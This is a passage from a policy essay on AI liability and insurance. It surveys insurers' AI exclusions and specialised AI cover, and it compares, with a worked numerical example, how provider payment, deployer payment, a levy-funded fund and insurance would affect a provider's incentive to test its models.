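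The exclusions spread in 2026. CSIS cites an April report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. It also counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for exclusions during the year. Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, and many older policies still cover AI because they do not mention it. But by November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies, and warned brokers that most of their clients had not checked their cover.

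John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said such broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He has an interest in this, since brokers earn money when clients can buy cover, but he has a point, because a firm may not know that a supplier's software contains a language model.

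Some insurers now sell AI policies. CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and that underwriters at Beazley ask clients how they govern their AI before insuring them. The limits are low, at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re's policy for model errors is at the top of that range, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the same article, the head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody offers it. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds, as CSIS notes.

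Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen that supports the insurers' distinction. Eling considers operational errors insurable when their causes are clear and losses are limited. He finds losses much harder to insure when a failure hits many organisations at once or when responsibility is unclear. He recommends narrow cover, low limits and premiums based on scenarios, because there are too few past claims to calculate premiums from.

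### Four ways to pay

An arrangement should encourage the provider to prevent the next defect, and the invoice example allows a rough comparison. Suppose that, before releasing the model, the provider could have run a test costing one million euros that was certain to reveal the fault. Without the test, the chance of such a fault was 20 per cent. With a possible total loss of L = 12.5 million euros, the test is worth its price to society, because it avoids an expected loss of 2.5 million. A provider that looks only at its own costs will run the test if

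$$c < p \cdot s \cdot L$$

where c is the cost of the test, p the probability of the fault and s the share of the loss that the provider would bear.

| Arrangement | Provider's part of the loss | Most it would spend on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example above | 0.5 million euros | 0.1 million euros |
| Provider pays everything | 12.5 million euros | 2.5 million euros |
| Deployers pay everything, including the correction | 0 | 0 |
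| Fund to which this provider contributes 30% | 3.75 million euros | 0.75 million euros |
| Insurance with a deductible of 2 million euros | 2 million euros | 0.4 million euros, plus any saving on premiums |

Only the provider that pays the full cost would run the test. The calculation leaves out reputation, which may be worth more to a provider than any of these sums. But customers can punish a careless provider only if they learn about the fault and can switch to another provider.

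Having the provider pay is the quickest arrangement for hosted models, because the company that controls the model also controls the budget. It is fair when the fault lies in the model, but it makes deployers careless if the provider compensates them for everything. If a program that checks payments against orders cost 500 euros per firm, all 2,000 firms could have had it for one million euros and avoided most of the five million in late charges. But a firm that expected full compensation would have had no financial reason to install it. European product law addresses this by letting courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault.

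A deployer knows what its agent does and can limit the damage, so it should pay for faults in its own instructions and tools. But it cannot inspect or repair a hosted model, so charging it for the model's faults would not prevent the next one. Charging it would also slow the correction, because a small firm may put off retesting while the old version seems to work.

A fund financed by a levy on providers can pay at once and leave the question of blame for later, but only if it already exists when the fault appears. Creating one takes legislation, and the German government and states spent part of 2012 settling how to divide even the much simpler cost of the inverter retrofit. A fund is fair to victims but less fair to careful providers, who pay for the mistakes of others. Basing each provider's contributions on its record of faults would reduce that unfairness.

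An insurer can demand precautions before anything goes wrong. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* expects cover to depend increasingly on human approval, monitoring and records of what agents did. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should reward such measures instead of excluding AI. In the example, a premium discount of just over 0.6 million euros would persuade the insured provider to run the test. But insurers can offer the right discount only if they can tell a careful company from a careless one. CSIS considers this insurers' greatest difficulty, because they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Claims also take time, so insurance helps more with covering the harm than with speeding up the correction.

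### The case for sharing the cost

A fund makes most sense when the people who must act are not the people in danger. Suppose the agents of 2,000 firms overload a public emergency line, and each firm would have to spend 2,000 euros to move to a corrected version. The firms lose nothing by waiting. If the disruption costs the public one million euros a day, covering the firms' combined cost of four million euros is worthwhile if it brings the correction forward by more than four days. Germany paid for its solar retrofit for much the same reason.

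Without a compensation scheme, some victims would get nothing, because a small provider may go bankrupt or nobody may know who modified an open-weight model. The European directive allows member states to compensate injured people in such cases through sectoral schemes, preferably ones not funded by public revenue, though this helps only with the kinds of damage the directive covers.

If private insurers will not cover losses that happen all at once, a law that makes the provider pay for everything can recover no more than the provider's assets. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, under which reactor operators buy private insurance and then jointly pay for larger losses. Each AI company would have a reason to watch the others, because it would share the cost of their failures.

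### The case against

The German subsidy could not encourage anyone to install additional faulty inverters. The corrected rule already applied to new plants when the retrofit began, so the number of faulty inverters was fixed and customers paid only once to correct them. AI providers keep releasing new models, so a fund that covered their corrections would have to pay repeatedly, and each payment would make it a little cheaper to release the next model without enough testing.

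A general AI levy would also charge the customers of careful providers, some of them small firms, for the design choices of companies that can afford to spend billions of dollars on insurance. In the German retrofit, by contrast, solar owners had only followed the rules, and each household paid very little. Germany did make owners share the cost in its 2015 programme, once it was dealing with fewer and larger plants.

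This objection is decisive for the ordinary cost of correction. The provider should pay to find and repair faults in its model, and could reasonably be made to reimburse deployers for urgent retesting, at a flat rate so that they still have a reason to keep costs down. The objection is weaker for sudden losses beyond what any provider or insurer can pay, because a larger bill does little to make a company more careful if it would go bankrupt either way. A fund that covered only those losses, victims with nobody to sue, and urgent corrections that protect outsiders would preserve most of the provider's incentive to be careful, especially if providers financed it and those with more faults paid more.
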